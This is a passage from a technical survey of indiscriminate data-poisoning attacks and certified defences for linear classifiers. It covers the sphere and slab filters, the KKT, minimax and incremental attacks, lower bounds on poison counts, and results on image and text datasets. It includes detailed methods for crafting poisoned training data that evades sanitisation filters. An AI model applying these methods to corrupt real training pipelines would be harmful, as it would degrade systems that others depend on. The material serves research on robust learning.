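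1. finds the feasible point with the largest loss under the current model and adds it to the poisoned set;
2. computes U for the current model and keeps the lowest value so far, U*;
3. moves the model in the direction that lowers U, using the gradient of the average clean loss plus ε times the gradient of the loss at the point it has just found.

The third operation also rescales the weights when necessary to keep their length within ρ.

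After the last round, U* is an upper bound on M. Training a model on the clean data and the collected points gives a lower bound, because those points are one particular attack. The gap between the two bounds limits how much better any other attack could do by this measure.

The same argument that justifies the algorithm also limits this distance. It uses regret, which is the total loss of an online learner minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. In round t, the learner has model θ_t and its loss is the average clean loss plus ε · ℓ(θ_t; x_t, y_t), where (x_t, y_t) is the worst feasible point for θ_t. Over T = εn rounds:

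- The learner's average loss is the average of U(θ_t), which is at least U*.
- The best fixed model has an average loss of min over θ of [(1/n) · Σ ℓ over the clean data + (ε/T) · Σ ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t)]. Since ε/T = 1/n, this is exactly the loss of a victim who trains on the clean data and the T collected points.

The difference between these two averages is the average regret, so

U* − (training loss caused by the attack) ≤ Regret(T)/T.

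A learner with low regret does nearly as well as the best single model in hindsight, so no single model can do much better on all the collected points than the changing model did on each in turn. The collected points therefore form an attack that is close to optimal for M.

This algorithm's average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant, and in favourable cases as fast as log(T)/T. Because T is the number of poisoned points, the guarantee is weaker for small datasets and small budgets. With 1,800 training examples and a 3% budget, the algorithm runs for only 54 rounds. The version that Koh and colleagues describe adds some initial rounds and discards their points.

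### The sphere and slab filters

To apply the method, the defender needs a filter that makes the worst feasible point quick to find. Steinhardt and colleagues study two such filters, both based on the class centres. Let μ_y be the average of the examples with label y, and μ_−y the average of the other class.

- The *sphere* filter removes a point if it is too far from the centre of its class. It keeps points with ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.
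- The *slab* filter considers only the direction that separates the two classes, and removes a point if it is too far from its class centre along that line. It keeps points with |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y, where the angle brackets denote an inner product.

Together, the two filters leave the attacker a ball around each class centre, cut off by two parallel planes. The hinge loss is largest where y⟨θ, x⟩ is smallest, so for each label the algorithm solves

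minimise y⟨θ, x⟩ subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y² and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y,

and then keeps whichever of the two points has the larger loss. This is a small convex problem with a linear objective, which standard software for quadratic programs can solve.

The slab filter addresses the most obvious way to do harm, which is to place points labelled as one class where the other class lies. A sphere wide enough to keep most legitimate examples may let such points through. Koh and colleagues tested their gradient attack on a model that tells 1s from 7s. Without the slab filter, a budget of only 1% raised the error rate from 0.7% to 4%, but with it, even a 3% budget had no appreciable effect.

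### Results when the attacker cannot move the filter

In their first experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues gave the defender an "oracle" filter built around the true class centres, which poisoned data cannot shift. No real defender has such a filter, but if attacks succeed even against it, real defenders are probably vulnerable too.

The experiments trained support vector machines on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each converted by a pretrained neural network into 2,048 features. Without poison, the error rate was about 1% on both. With a budget of 30%, none of the attacks tested raised it above 4%.

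The certified limits are 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. A limit on the average hinge loss is also a limit on the error rate, because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means at most 7% errors.

These figures leave out the sampling error from the first step. With δ = 5%, the bracket in the formula for that error comes to 0.028 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.076 for Dogfish. This value is multiplied by ρR, which must be at least 1 for the model to reach zero hinge loss on any example. Including this error would therefore raise the limits to at least 10% and 17%. Such formulas are usually pessimistic, and the measured test errors were far lower, but the limits are certified only up to the approximations.

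On both image datasets, the attack nearly matched the upper bound. Except at small budgets, the model also fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so their loss added little to the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues think this is because the model can easily fit any point that passes the filter without fitting the rest of the data worse. The algorithm could place poison anywhere in the feasible set, but it put most of it near a single point on the boundary.

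The oracle filter protected text much less well. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews described by their word counts, the attack raised the error rate from 12% to 23% with a budget of only 3%. The reviews have a very large number of features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so the attacker has many ways to construct harmful points that pass the filter.

The bound is also much looser on text. Word counts must be whole numbers, which turns the search for the worst point into an integer program that can be very slow to solve. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped this requirement when they computed the upper bound. The bound remains valid, but it also covers attacks that use impossible documents, such as one that contains a word 0.3 times. The attack has to use whole counts. Steinhardt and colleagues found these with an approximate integer solver for the Enron emails, but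 IMDB was too large for the solver, so they rounded fractional counts at random. The gap between the bound and the attack was large on both datasets. The true worst case could be anywhere in that gap, so the 23% on IMDB is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

### Results when the attacker can move the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the training data, which include the poison. This made both image datasets vulnerable to an attacker with a budget of 30%. On MNIST-1-7, the attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% and the average hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22% and the loss from 0.05 to 0.59.

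The attack works by moving a class centre, which rotates the slab. Suppose two equally common classes, red and blue, have centres at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the attacker places all the poison, labelled red, at (5, 8), further right than the blue centre. With the true centres, the poison's slab score is |⟨(8, 8), (−6, 0)⟩| = 48, which is more than the 36 that a point at the blue centre would get if it were labelled red.

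But a budget of 30% is 0.3n points, and the clean red class has only 0.5n. The poison therefore makes up 3/8 of everything labelled red and pulls the estimated red centre to (0, 3). The line between the centres now runs in the direction (−3, 3). The poison differs from the new red centre by (5, 5), which is at right angles to that line, so its slab score is zero. Its distance from the red centre has also fallen from 11.3 to 7.1, so it passes the sphere more easily. With a budget of 3%, the poison would make up less than 6% of the red class and could barely move the centre.

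The strongest attack is harder to compute in this setting because whether one poisoned point passes the filter depends on where all the others are, so finding a single worst point is no longer enough. For a support vector machine with two classes, Steinhardt and colleagues show that at most four locations are needed, two in each class. Points at one location add to the hinge loss, while points at the other have no hinge loss and only help to shift the centre. Four locations are enough because two loss-adding locations in the same class can be replaced by their average without changing the centre or the total loss.

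Once the attacker has decided how much poison goes to each location, the problem depends only on the inner products between seven vectors: the four locations, the two clean centres and the model. The attacker can then find the best locations by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem, over the 7 × 7 matrix of these products. The algorithm tries many random divisions of the poison among the four locations and keeps the most damaging.

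This removes some of the method's guarantees. If two attacks each pass the filter, a mixture of them may not, so the regret argument no longer ensures that the attack comes close to the bound. Random sampling can also miss the most damaging division of the poison, which makes the computed upper bound too low. With these reservations, the method certifies low loss for small budgets. On MNIST-1-7, the training loss stayed at or below 0.12 for budgets up to 5%, and the results on Dogfish were similar.

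Koh and colleagues later saw the same effect. Their gradient attack raised error on MNIST-1-7 by 7.5 points at this budget when they accounted for how the poison was shifting the filter, but by only 1.1 points when they treated the filter as fixed.

They also did more damage to Dogfish than the oracle results might suggest, raising its error rate from 1% to 8% with a budget of only 3%. This is consistent with the certificate, which applies to one particular filter. Koh and colleagues set their filters to remove 5% of each class, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues' example thresholds remove 30% of the data. A stricter filter restricts the attacker more, but the clean points it discards are then less safe to ignore.

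### Limits of the certificate

The defender has to run the method on data known to be clean, so someone who has already collected possibly poisoned data can't use it to find out how bad the resulting model might be. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the method for the design stage, when a developer can test a proposed filter on several clean datasets before relying on it elsewhere.

The certificate also requires a convex loss. With a neural network, training may not reach the global minimum, and an attacker could try to steer it towards a bad local minimum. The algorithm might still produce useful attacks, but U* would no longer be an upper bound on the damage.

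Even for convex learners, M can be a poor guide to the damage when the budget is small. As in the regression example, the attacker can raise the total loss by adding points that the model never fits, while the model stays accurate on clean data. Koh and colleagues identified this weakness in the original attack and changed the attack to avoid such points. They left open whether the same change could tighten the upper bound.

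### Later certificates

One way to remove this slack is to bound the clean loss directly. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) does this for an attacker who adds a fixed number of points with given labels and chooses their feature values between 0 and 1. There is no filter, and the attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data alone.

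They start from the fact that the victim's gradient is zero at the end of training. For logistic regression, this condition contains the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is not convex. To avoid it, they introduce a separate variable α for each example and use the expression

log(1 + e^t) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αt.

This expression is never negative, and it is zero only when α = σ(t). If the sum of these expressions over all examples is at most zero, each must be zero, so a single inequality enforces all the sigmoid relations. Combined with the condition on the gradient, that inequality is convex. After a further change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are products of two variables, each with a known range.

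A solver can then split the ranges into smaller and smaller pieces and compute an upper bound on the loss in each. Costa and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with at most 57 features. Within an hour per problem, their formulation gave much tighter upper bounds than the standard one, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult. Their preprocessing considerably narrowed the ranges of the variables for the clean data, but hardly narrowed the ranges of the variables for the poisoned points, which are the ones in the remaining products.

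*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a convex loss by writing the changes to the data, every step of gradient descent and the final test into one large optimisation problem. As in the 2017 method, any solution is a working attack and the solver's upper bound is a certificate. If the solver finishes, the damage done by the best attack it found equals the upper bound.

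The method scales poorly. On an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for five or fewer flipped labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid bound. The formulation can describe neural networks, but the experiments used only linear models, and each certificate holds for only one starting point for training and one order of the data.

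Both of these methods assume, like the original, that the attacker commits to the poison before training begins. This is a poor description of a system that learns continuously from its users, where an attacker can watch the model change and respond. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive a bound for that case. Each new data point is poisoned with probability ε, and the attacker chooses it from a fixed feasible set after seeing the current parameters θ. For any function h of the parameters, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most the largest value, over all θ and all feasible poison, of

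E[h(θ′)] − h(θ) + gain(θ),

where θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update and the gain might be the error on clean data. The bound holds because, over many updates, the changes in h cancel out and only the average gain is left. Any choice of h gives a valid bound, just as any θ did for U, and the aim is to find one that makes the bound low.

Bose and colleagues worked out how to compute such bounds for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also used the bounds to choose the amount of regularisation or added noise, by minimising the loss without an attack plus a multiple of the certified loss under attack. Since an online learner does not know its data distribution in advance, they chose settings that do well on average over a family of simulated distributions. The protection therefore depends on how closely that family resembles the data that arrive.

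## Choosing a bad model first and solving for the data that produces it

In the KKT attack, introduced by Koh and colleagues, the attacker first picks a target model, a set of parameters that would make the victim inaccurate, and then solves for poisoned data that make training produce it. In the gradient and minimax attacks, the attacker chooses poisoned points without first fixing a target model.

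Choosing the target model first removes the inner training problem from the attacker's optimization. With a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, training produces the target model exactly when the gradient of the training objective is zero at the target's parameters. The attacker therefore only has to find poisoned points that make this gradient zero, without working out how the trained model changes when a poisoned point changes.

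For example, suppose the target slope in the small regression from earlier is zero. The gradient of the squared loss at one point is (wx − y)x, leaving out a common factor of 2. At w = 0, the 1,000 clean points have a total gradient of −1,000, and a poisoned point at x = 3, y = −3 has a gradient of 9. Cancelling the clean gradient therefore takes 1,000/9, or about 111.1, such points. Rounding up gives the earlier figure of 112 without any training.

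### Cancelling the gradient of the clean data

Let θ* be the target model and g the average gradient of the loss over the n clean points at θ*. Training on the mixed data produces θ* if

g + (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ*; x, y) + (1 + ε)λθ* = 0,

where the sum runs over the poisoned points. The factor 1 + ε is there because the penalty is weighed against an average over all the points, clean and poisoned. Koh and colleagues leave it out, which makes little difference at a budget of 3%.

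The attacker needs to compute g and the penalty term only once. The attacker then looks for feasible points whose gradients add up to a known vector. There may be no such points within the budget, so the attacker minimises the squared length of the left-hand side instead. If the minimum is zero, the victim learns the target model exactly. Otherwise it learns some other model, which the attacker hopes is close to the target.

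### Why two locations are enough

With a 3% budget on the Enron emails, the attacker adds 124 points with 5,116 features each, and so must choose about 634,000 numbers. Koh and colleagues proved that the points need only two distinct locations, which reduces the count to about 10,000.

Their theorem covers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression. It assumes the filter is fixed and the feasible points of each class form a convex set, so any weighted average of feasible points from the same class is also feasible. If some set of poisoned points makes the victim learn a model θ*, the attacker can produce the same model with no more points in total, placed at only two locations, one per class. The number of copies at each location may have to be fractional.

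The poison affects the trained model only through the sum of its gradients, so any two sets of poison with the same sum at θ* produce the same model. The proof therefore only has to show that the attacker can merge points of the same class without changing the sum.

For a support vector machine, a point inside the margin or on the wrong side has the gradient −yx. If two such points x₁ and x₂ are both labelled +1, their gradients add up to −(x₁ + x₂), and two copies of their midpoint give the same sum. The midpoint lies in the feasible set because that set is convex. It also has its full gradient, since both original points satisfy θ*·x ≤ 1 and so does their average. Repeating this merges all the positive points into one location, and the same argument works for the negative points. Points beyond the margin have zero gradient, so the attacker can drop them. A point exactly on the margin may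 contribute only part of its gradient, which is one way fractional copies arise.

In logistic regression, the gradient at a point is −σ(−yθ*·x) · yx, where σ is the sigmoid function. The factor σ(−yθ*·x) is larger for points that the target model fits badly, and the merged point is the average of the original points weighted by this factor. For example, suppose there is one feature, the target weight is 1, and two positive points lie at x = −2 and x = 2. Their factors are 0.88 and 0.12, so the merged point lies at about −1.52. Its own factor is 0.82, so 1.22 copies of it replace the original two points. Koh and colleagues show that merging never requires more copies than the number of points replaced, because the logarithm of the sigmoid is concave.

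The general form of the argument uses the Carathéodory number of a set, which is the smallest number c such that every weighted average of points in the set is also a weighted average of at most c points in the set. A filled disc has a Carathéodory number of 1, because any average of its points is itself in the disc. For two separate discs the number is 2, because any average can be found by averaging within each disc and then combining the two results. Here the set contains all the gradients that feasible points can have at θ*, and scaled-down versions of those gradients. For both learners it is the union of two convex sets, one per class, so its Carathéodory number is at most 2. For a support vector machine with k classes, the corresponding limit is k(k − 1) locations, or 90 for ten digits.

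The attacker may need thousands of copies of the theorem's two poisoned points, and every copy counts towards the budget. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) therefore warn, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, against concluding from the theorem that two points are enough.

The theorem also leaves some gaps between the ideal attack and a usable one:

- *Whole copies.* A real dataset can't contain 1.22 copies of a point. Rounding matters little with hundreds of copies, but it can matter with a handful. Costa and colleagues point out that merging may also change how many points each class has. They therefore could not use the theorem to simplify their own problem, which fixes those numbers.
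- *The penalty.* The proof assumes that the strength of the penalty does not depend on how many points there are. If the victim averages the loss, using fewer points shifts the balance slightly.
- *Whole-number features.* Word counts do not form a convex set, and rounding fractional counts at random scatters the copies. To keep the poison concentrated, Koh and colleagues repeat each rounded document two or three times.

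### When the remaining problem is convex

With two locations, x₊ and x₋, the attacker has to choose where they are and how to divide the budget into ε₊ and ε₋. For the hinge loss, the problem is to minimise

‖g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + (1 + ε)λθ*‖²

subject to θ*·x₊ ≤ 1 and θ*·x₋ ≥ −1, with both points in the feasible set. The two inequalities keep the points from lying beyond the margin, where they would have no effect.

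If ε₊ and ε₋ are fixed, the expression between the bars is linear in the two locations, so its squared length is convex. If the feasible set is also convex, standard software finds the global minimum, and the attack can't get stuck in a local optimum as the gradient attacks do. Making the division of the budget a variable too would make the problem non-convex, because of the products ε₊x₊ and ε₋x₋. Koh and colleagues therefore try seven divisions, from all positive to all negative, and keep the one that causes the highest test error.

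Logistic regression lacks this advantage even though its training loss is convex. The gradient of the loss contains the sigmoid of θ*·x, so moving a poisoned point changes both the direction and the size of that point's gradient. The attacker has to use local search instead, which Suya and colleagues found often fails. They tried to lower the accuracy of a logistic regression on the Dogfish photographs to about 67%. After 181 poisoned points, a budget of 10%, the KKT attack left the accuracy at 99.5%, slightly above the clean model's 98.5%.

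### Finding a target model

A useful target model should have a high error rate on test data but a low loss on the clean training data. The victim chooses the model with the lowest total loss over the clean and poisoned points. The clean model has a lower loss on the clean points than the target does, so the poisoned points have to make up the difference, and each feasible point can contribute only a limited amount. A target that fits the clean data nearly as well as the clean model therefore takes fewer poisoned points to reach.

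Koh and colleagues generate candidates in three steps:

1. Train a model θ_c on the clean data.
2. Take the test examples on which θ_c has a loss above some threshold, flip their labels, and add several copies of each to the clean data.
3. Train again on this enlarged dataset. The result is a candidate target.

The attacker uses the flipped examples only to find the target model and never sends them to the victim, so they don't have to pass the filter or stay within the budget.

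A short argument suggests why the clean loss stays low. Let m be the number of flipped copies. The target θ* minimises the loss on the enlarged dataset, so it does at least as well there as θ_c. Since losses are never negative, rearranging gives

L_clean(θ*) ≤ L_clean(θ_c) + (m/n) · L_flipped(θ_c),

where each L is an average loss. If the flipped copies amount to 5% of the clean data and θ_c has an average loss of 0.6 on them, the target's clean loss is at most 0.03 higher than the minimum.

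The selection in the second step keeps the last term small. Flipping an example with a hinge loss of 0.8 raises its loss to 1.2, whereas flipping one that the model gets right by a wide margin, with ys = 5, raises it from 0 to 6. The bound is only useful when there are few flipped copies. For the Enron emails, Koh and colleagues used up to 33 copies of each example, enough for the flipped data to outnumber the clean data, and the bound guarantees very little for such candidates.

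The two requirements also conflict when the training and test data come from the same distribution. A model that misclassifies 20% of the clean training data has an average hinge loss of at least 0.2 on it. A target that needs little poisoned data therefore misclassifies many examples, most of them narrowly.

Because no single threshold is best, Koh and colleagues generated 99 candidate target models for the Enron dataset. They discarded any candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, then attacked with each of the remaining 48. Aiming for a very inaccurate model that the victim could not reach sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a less inaccurate one.

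Suya and colleagues find targets by updating the model as they go and looking for high-loss examples under the updated model, instead of always using the clean one. These targets still meet the attacker's goal but have a much lower loss on clean data.

Lu and colleagues choose a bad model by altering the trained parameters directly instead of flipping labels. They follow the gradient that makes the model worse while limiting the size of the change. For logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits, a relative change of 0.5 in the parameters reduced accuracy from 92% to 70%. They then search for poison that produces the chosen model using Gradient Canceling, a refinement of the KKT attack. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the method as needing a target that is inaccurate but close to the original parameters. A small budget may not be enough to produce even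 a close target, because this depends on the gradients that feasible points can supply.

### Target models in the minimax attack

Koh and colleagues also used target models to stop the minimax attack from wasting a small budget on points that the victim never fits. The attacker looks for the point with the highest loss under the current model, but only among points whose loss under a chosen target model θ* is at most 0.25. Such a point pulls the learner towards the target, because the target fits it well and the current model does not. For the hinge loss, the constraint is yθ*·x ≥ 0.75, which is linear in x, so finding the highest-loss point is no harder than before.

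The constraint also helps the poison get past a filter that removes badly fitted points. Against such a filter on Enron, the minimax attack reached an error rate of only 10% without target models, even with the better rounding of word counts. With target models, it reached at least 23.7% against every filter tested.

### What the three attacks cost

Koh and colleagues compared these two attacks with the influence attack, their improved gradient attack. Each attack had a 3% budget and targeted a support vector machine trained on the Enron emails. The table gives the time each attack took to reach an error rate of 17%, and its highest error rate against the filter that worked best against it.

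| Attack | Time to reach 17% error | Final error | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 286 minutes | 18.3% | Repeated retraining and solving systems with the Hessian |
| KKT | 27 seconds | 22.5% | One small convex problem per target and division of the budget |
| Minimax with target models | 28 minutes | 23.7% | A search for the worst point in every round |

The KKT attack was more than 600 times faster than the influence attack, although only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The time for the minimax attack covers only its first target model, which already gave an error rate of 23.0%.

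The differences in final error are less informative. Random rounding makes the results vary, so the gap between 22.5% and 23.7% may mean little. The influence attack also caused more error, above 20%, when it updated its estimate of the filter during the search, but none of the attacks did this in this comparison.

An attack's speed matters more on large datasets. The influence attack was too slow to run on the IMDB film reviews, but the KKT attack raised the error rate there from 12% to 27.8%, and the minimax attack raised it to 29.2%.

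The attacks also differ in how well they work when the attacker wrongly guesses the victim's regularisation strength. Koh and colleagues built all three for a strength of 0.09 and then trained a victim with 0.009, using a filter based on distance from the class centres. The influence attack produced an error rate below 10%, while the minimax attack still reached 22%. Under this filter, stronger regularisation generally made the victim less accurate. Koh and colleagues suggest that a strongly regularised model is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse.

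### Where the KKT attack fails

Costa and colleagues note that the KKT attack considers only the target models its heuristic generates, so it can miss a more damaging one. Their approach, which optimises the model and the poison together, lowered the accuracy of a logistic-regression spam filter by 26 percentage points with a 5% poisoning budget and no data filter. Searching for a local optimum from five random starting points took about 68 seconds.

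The attack also scales badly to many classes. With k classes, the attacker has to decide how to divide the budget among as many as k(k − 1) locations, and the number of divisions to try grows exponentially with k². The minimax attack avoids this search because it picks a label along with each new point. On all ten MNIST digits, with a 3% budget, it raised a support vector machine's error rate from 7.5% to at least 13.7%.

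The method also does not carry over directly to every convex loss. Koh and colleagues proved the two-point theorem for margin losses, which depend on the product ys, under further conditions on their shape. Even for these losses, the convex search works only if the gradient is linear in the poisoned point's features, as it is for the hinge loss.

With too few points, the attack can fail almost completely. Suya and colleagues chose as their target model a support vector machine that misclassifies about 17% of the digits 1 and 7. With 6,192 poisoned points, a budget of 48%, the KKT attack reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 82.7%. With four-fifths as many points, accuracy was still 98.3%. They think the attack fails in such cases because it tries to reproduce the target exactly with too few points to do so. The length of the leftover gradient is also a poor guide to how far the victim will end up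 from the target, because even a small leftover gradient can move the parameters a long way in directions where the training objective is nearly flat.

An attacker needs to know roughly how many poisoning points the target model requires, but the KKT attack takes that number as an input instead of calculating it. Changing the number means solving the whole problem again, because the best locations for 100 points may not include the best locations for 50. For this reason, Suya and colleagues tested the attack with only five different numbers of points per target.

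## Adding points one at a time, and the fewest points that can suffice

Suya and colleagues designed an attack that adds one point at a time until the victim's model is close enough to the target, so the attacker doesn't have to fix the number of points in advance. They also derived a lower bound on the number of points any attack needs to produce a given model, so they could check how far their attack was from the best possible one.

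### Picking the next point

The attacker starts with the clean data, a target model θ_p and no poison, and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the poisoned points chosen so far, exactly as the victim would.
2. Find the feasible point where the loss of θ_t exceeds the loss of the target by the most, which means maximising ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y).
3. Add that point to the poison.

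The target fits such a point much better than the current model does, so adding it makes the training objective favour the target more. The subtraction replaces the cut-off that Koh and colleagues put on the target's loss in the minimax attack.

The attacker can stop at a fixed budget, a chosen accuracy or a chosen distance from the target. An attacker who later finds they can add only 100 points can use the first 100.

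For a support vector machine, the difference between two hinge losses is made up of linear pieces, so the attack can use a standard solver to find the best point in each piece and then keep the best of these. Most of the computation goes into training a new model for every poisoned point, and Lu and colleagues describe the attack as rather computationally demanding for this reason. Adding two copies of each point roughly halved the running time on MNIST-1-7 and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

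### Loss-based distance

To measure how close a model is to the target, Suya and colleagues use the quantity that the attacker maximises in the second step:

D(θ₁, θ₂) = max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ₁; x, y) − ℓ(θ₂; x, y)].

They call this the loss-based distance, and θ₁ is ε-close to θ₂ if the distance is at most ε. If each of two models is ε-close to the other, their losses differ by at most ε on every possible input.

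The two directions can give different values. For example, with the hinge loss and one feature between −10 and 10, the loss of the weight 1 can exceed that of the weight 0 by as much as 10, at a point that the weight 1 gets badly wrong. The loss of the weight 0 can exceed that of the weight 1 by at most 1, because the weight 0 has a loss of 1 everywhere and the hinge loss is never negative.

For the hinge loss, closeness in this sense also limits the difference between the parameters. If the absolute weights of each model add up to at most r and the features can take any value, then the absolute differences between the weights of two ε-close models add up to at most rε.

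### Why the attack converges

The convergence theorem applies to attainable targets, which are models that training on some dataset would produce as the unique minimiser. Let L be the total loss on the N clean points, θ_c the clean model, and λR(θ) the penalty on large weights. Among the models that the attacker trains in T rounds, at least one is ε-close to the target, with

ε = [α(T) + L(θ_p) − L(θ_c) + Nλ(R(θ_p) − R(θ_c))] / (γT).

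Here α(T) is the regret of an online learner, and γ is a positive constant that accounts for the penalty. In the published 2021 version, Suya and colleagues require the target to be attainable even with slightly stronger regularisation, which keeps γ away from zero.

The online learner in the proof is "follow the leader", which in each round uses the model with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. The proof treats the whole clean dataset as an opening round and each poisoned point as one further round. The total loss over the earlier rounds is then the victim's training objective, so the leader is always the model that the attacker has just trained. Leaving out the penalty, the argument runs as follows:

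- The learner's total loss exceeds that of any fixed model, including the target, by at most α(T).
- In the opening round, the clean model does better than the target by L(θ_p) − L(θ_c).
- In every later round, the learner does worse than the target by exactly D(θ_t, θ_p), because the attacker chose the point where the difference is largest.
- The T distances therefore add up to at most α(T) + L(θ_p) − L(θ_c).

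The smallest distance can't exceed the average, which gives the theorem. The guarantee covers the best of the T models, but not necessarily the last one. This is only a small limitation for the attacker, who knows every distance and can keep only the points that led to the best model.

Suya and colleagues give two rates of convergence. In the abstract of their first version, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of points added. This matches a regret that grows like √T, the usual guarantee for online learning with losses that are convex but not strongly convex. The first remark on the theorem gives a faster rate, log(T)/T, when the penalty is strongly convex and the loss has bounded gradients. Ignoring constants, the two rates at 10,000 points are 0.01 and 0.0009. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions the square root.

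The rate is faster because curvature builds up with each round. After N clean points and t poisoned ones, one more point can move the minimum by at most a constant times 1/(N + t). The regret is therefore at most about (G²/2λ) · log(1 + T/N), where G is an upper bound on the length of the gradients. With a 5% budget, the logarithm is only 0.049, so unless λ is tiny, the distance depends mainly on how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does.

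*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) proves convergence for a different attack, aimed at intelligent transport systems. The attacker uses a kind of one-sided derivative to adjust the poisoned data so that the squared distance between the trained solution and the target shrinks. The proof assumes that the victim's problem has a unique solution that changes at a limited rate as the data change. It shows that the attack can reach an attainable target, but not how few points this takes.

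### The lower bound

The victim never chooses the target if some other model has a lower training objective on the mixed data. For any rival model θ, define

z(θ) = [L(θ_p) − L(θ) + Nλ(R(θ_p) − R(θ))] / [D(θ, θ_p) + λ(R(θ) − R(θ_p))].

The numerator is how much lower the rival's loss is than the target's on the clean data, with the penalty included. The denominator is the most that one poisoned point can reduce this difference. By the theorem, no attack can produce θ_p with fewer than z(θ) points, whichever rival θ is used.

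With fewer than z(θ) poison points, the rival θ still fits the mixed data better than the target does, so training cannot end at the target. This holds for every rival, so the largest z(θ) is also a valid lower bound on the number of points needed.

The choice of rival matters a lot. In the small regression from earlier, the target slope was 0 and the feasible set limited x and y to values between −3 and 3. A rival with slope w between 0 and 1 leads by 1,000(2w − w²) on the clean data. A poisoned point at (3, −3) reduces that lead by 9w² + 18w, so

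z(w) = 1,000(2 − w) / (9(2 + w)).

The clean model, with w = 1, gives a bound of 37 points. A rival with w = 0.1 gives 100.5, and as w approaches 0 the bound approaches 111.1, the number of points needed to cancel the clean gradient.

A standard minimax theorem explains this agreement. When the loss is convex and the feasible set is closed and bounded, the theorem implies that the largest z(θ) over all rivals equals the number of points needed to make the target a minimiser, if the attacker could use fractional copies. The best rival is hard to find in practice. Suya and colleagues try every model that the attacker trains during the attack, because the attack has already computed the loss-based distance for each, and report the highest bound.

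### How distance replaces numbers

In one example, 100 clean points lie on a line, each at +1 or −1 with a label equal to its position, so label times position is always +1. The learner has a single weight w and minimises the hinge loss without a penalty. The attacker's target is w = −0.1, which misclassifies all 100 points.

The target's total clean loss is 110. A rival weight between −0.1 and 1 has a clean loss of 100(1 − w), so it leads by 100w + 10. Suppose that label times position may be as low as −10 for a poisoned point. At −10, the target has no loss and the rival has a loss of 1 + 10w. The bound is therefore

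(100w + 10) / (10w + 1) = 10 points

for every such rival.

With ten points at −10, the target is a minimiser but not the only one, because the total loss on the mixed data is 110 for every weight from −0.1 to 1, including weights that classify all the clean data correctly. With 11 points, the target is the only minimiser. The incremental attack also needs 11 points here. With nine or fewer, the trained weight is exactly 1 and the model makes no mistakes, so an attacker who stopped there would have seen no damage.

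If label times position cannot go below −1, one point can reduce the rival's lead by only w + 0.1, and the bound rises to 100 points. If the limit is −d, with d between 1 and 10, the bound is 100/d. A point's pull on the weight is proportional to its distance from the origin, so an attacker who can place points ten times further out needs a tenth as many.

For this target, placing points beyond −10 does not reduce the number needed, because the target already fits them by a wide enough margin that their gradient at the target is zero. With a different target, a single point at −111 moves the trained weight to about −0.009, which is negative and so misclassifies all 100 clean points. Even a filter that only limits how far out points can lie therefore forces the attacker to use more of them.

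### Measured counts and bounds

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines trained on MNIST-1-7 (13,007 images) and Dogfish (1,800 images). They used Koh and colleagues' method to generate target models with roughly the error rates listed below. The attack stopped once the trained model was 0.1-close to the target on MNIST-1-7 or 2.0-close on Dogfish. The defender used no filter.

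| Dataset | Intended error | Points used | Budget | Error reached | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5% | 1,737 | 13.4% | 5.4% | 874 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 5,458 | 42.0% | 9.8% | 3,850 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% | 6,192 | 47.6% | 14.1% | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 10% | 32 | 1.8% | 10.2% | 15 |
| Dogfish | 20% | 89 | 4.9% | 18.0% | 45 |
| Dogfish | 30% | 169 | 9.4% | 28.3% | 83 |

On Dogfish, and for the 5% target on MNIST-1-7, the attack used about twice as many points as the bound. It used only 12–16% more points than the bound against a model that predicts income from census records, where the goal was to misclassify everyone in one group.

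Each bound applies to the model that the attack produced, which is close but not identical to the original target. Suya and colleagues also derived a bound that covers every model ε-close to the target, but it can be very weak because it subtracts Nkε from the numerator, where k is a constant that converts closeness in one direction into closeness in the other. Even with k = 1, the subtracted term is about 1,300 on MNIST-1-7, more than half of the 5% target's total clean loss of 2,255.

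The gap could mean that the attack uses more points than necessary or that the bound is too low. Suya and colleagues think the first is more likely, because the bound peaked partway through each run and running the attack for longer did not raise it. However, they computed the bound using only the models that the attack produced along the way, and another model might give a higher bound. The KKT attack left a similar gap on MNIST-1-7, where it used 1,737 points to produce a model for which the bound was 856.

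### Comparison with other attacks

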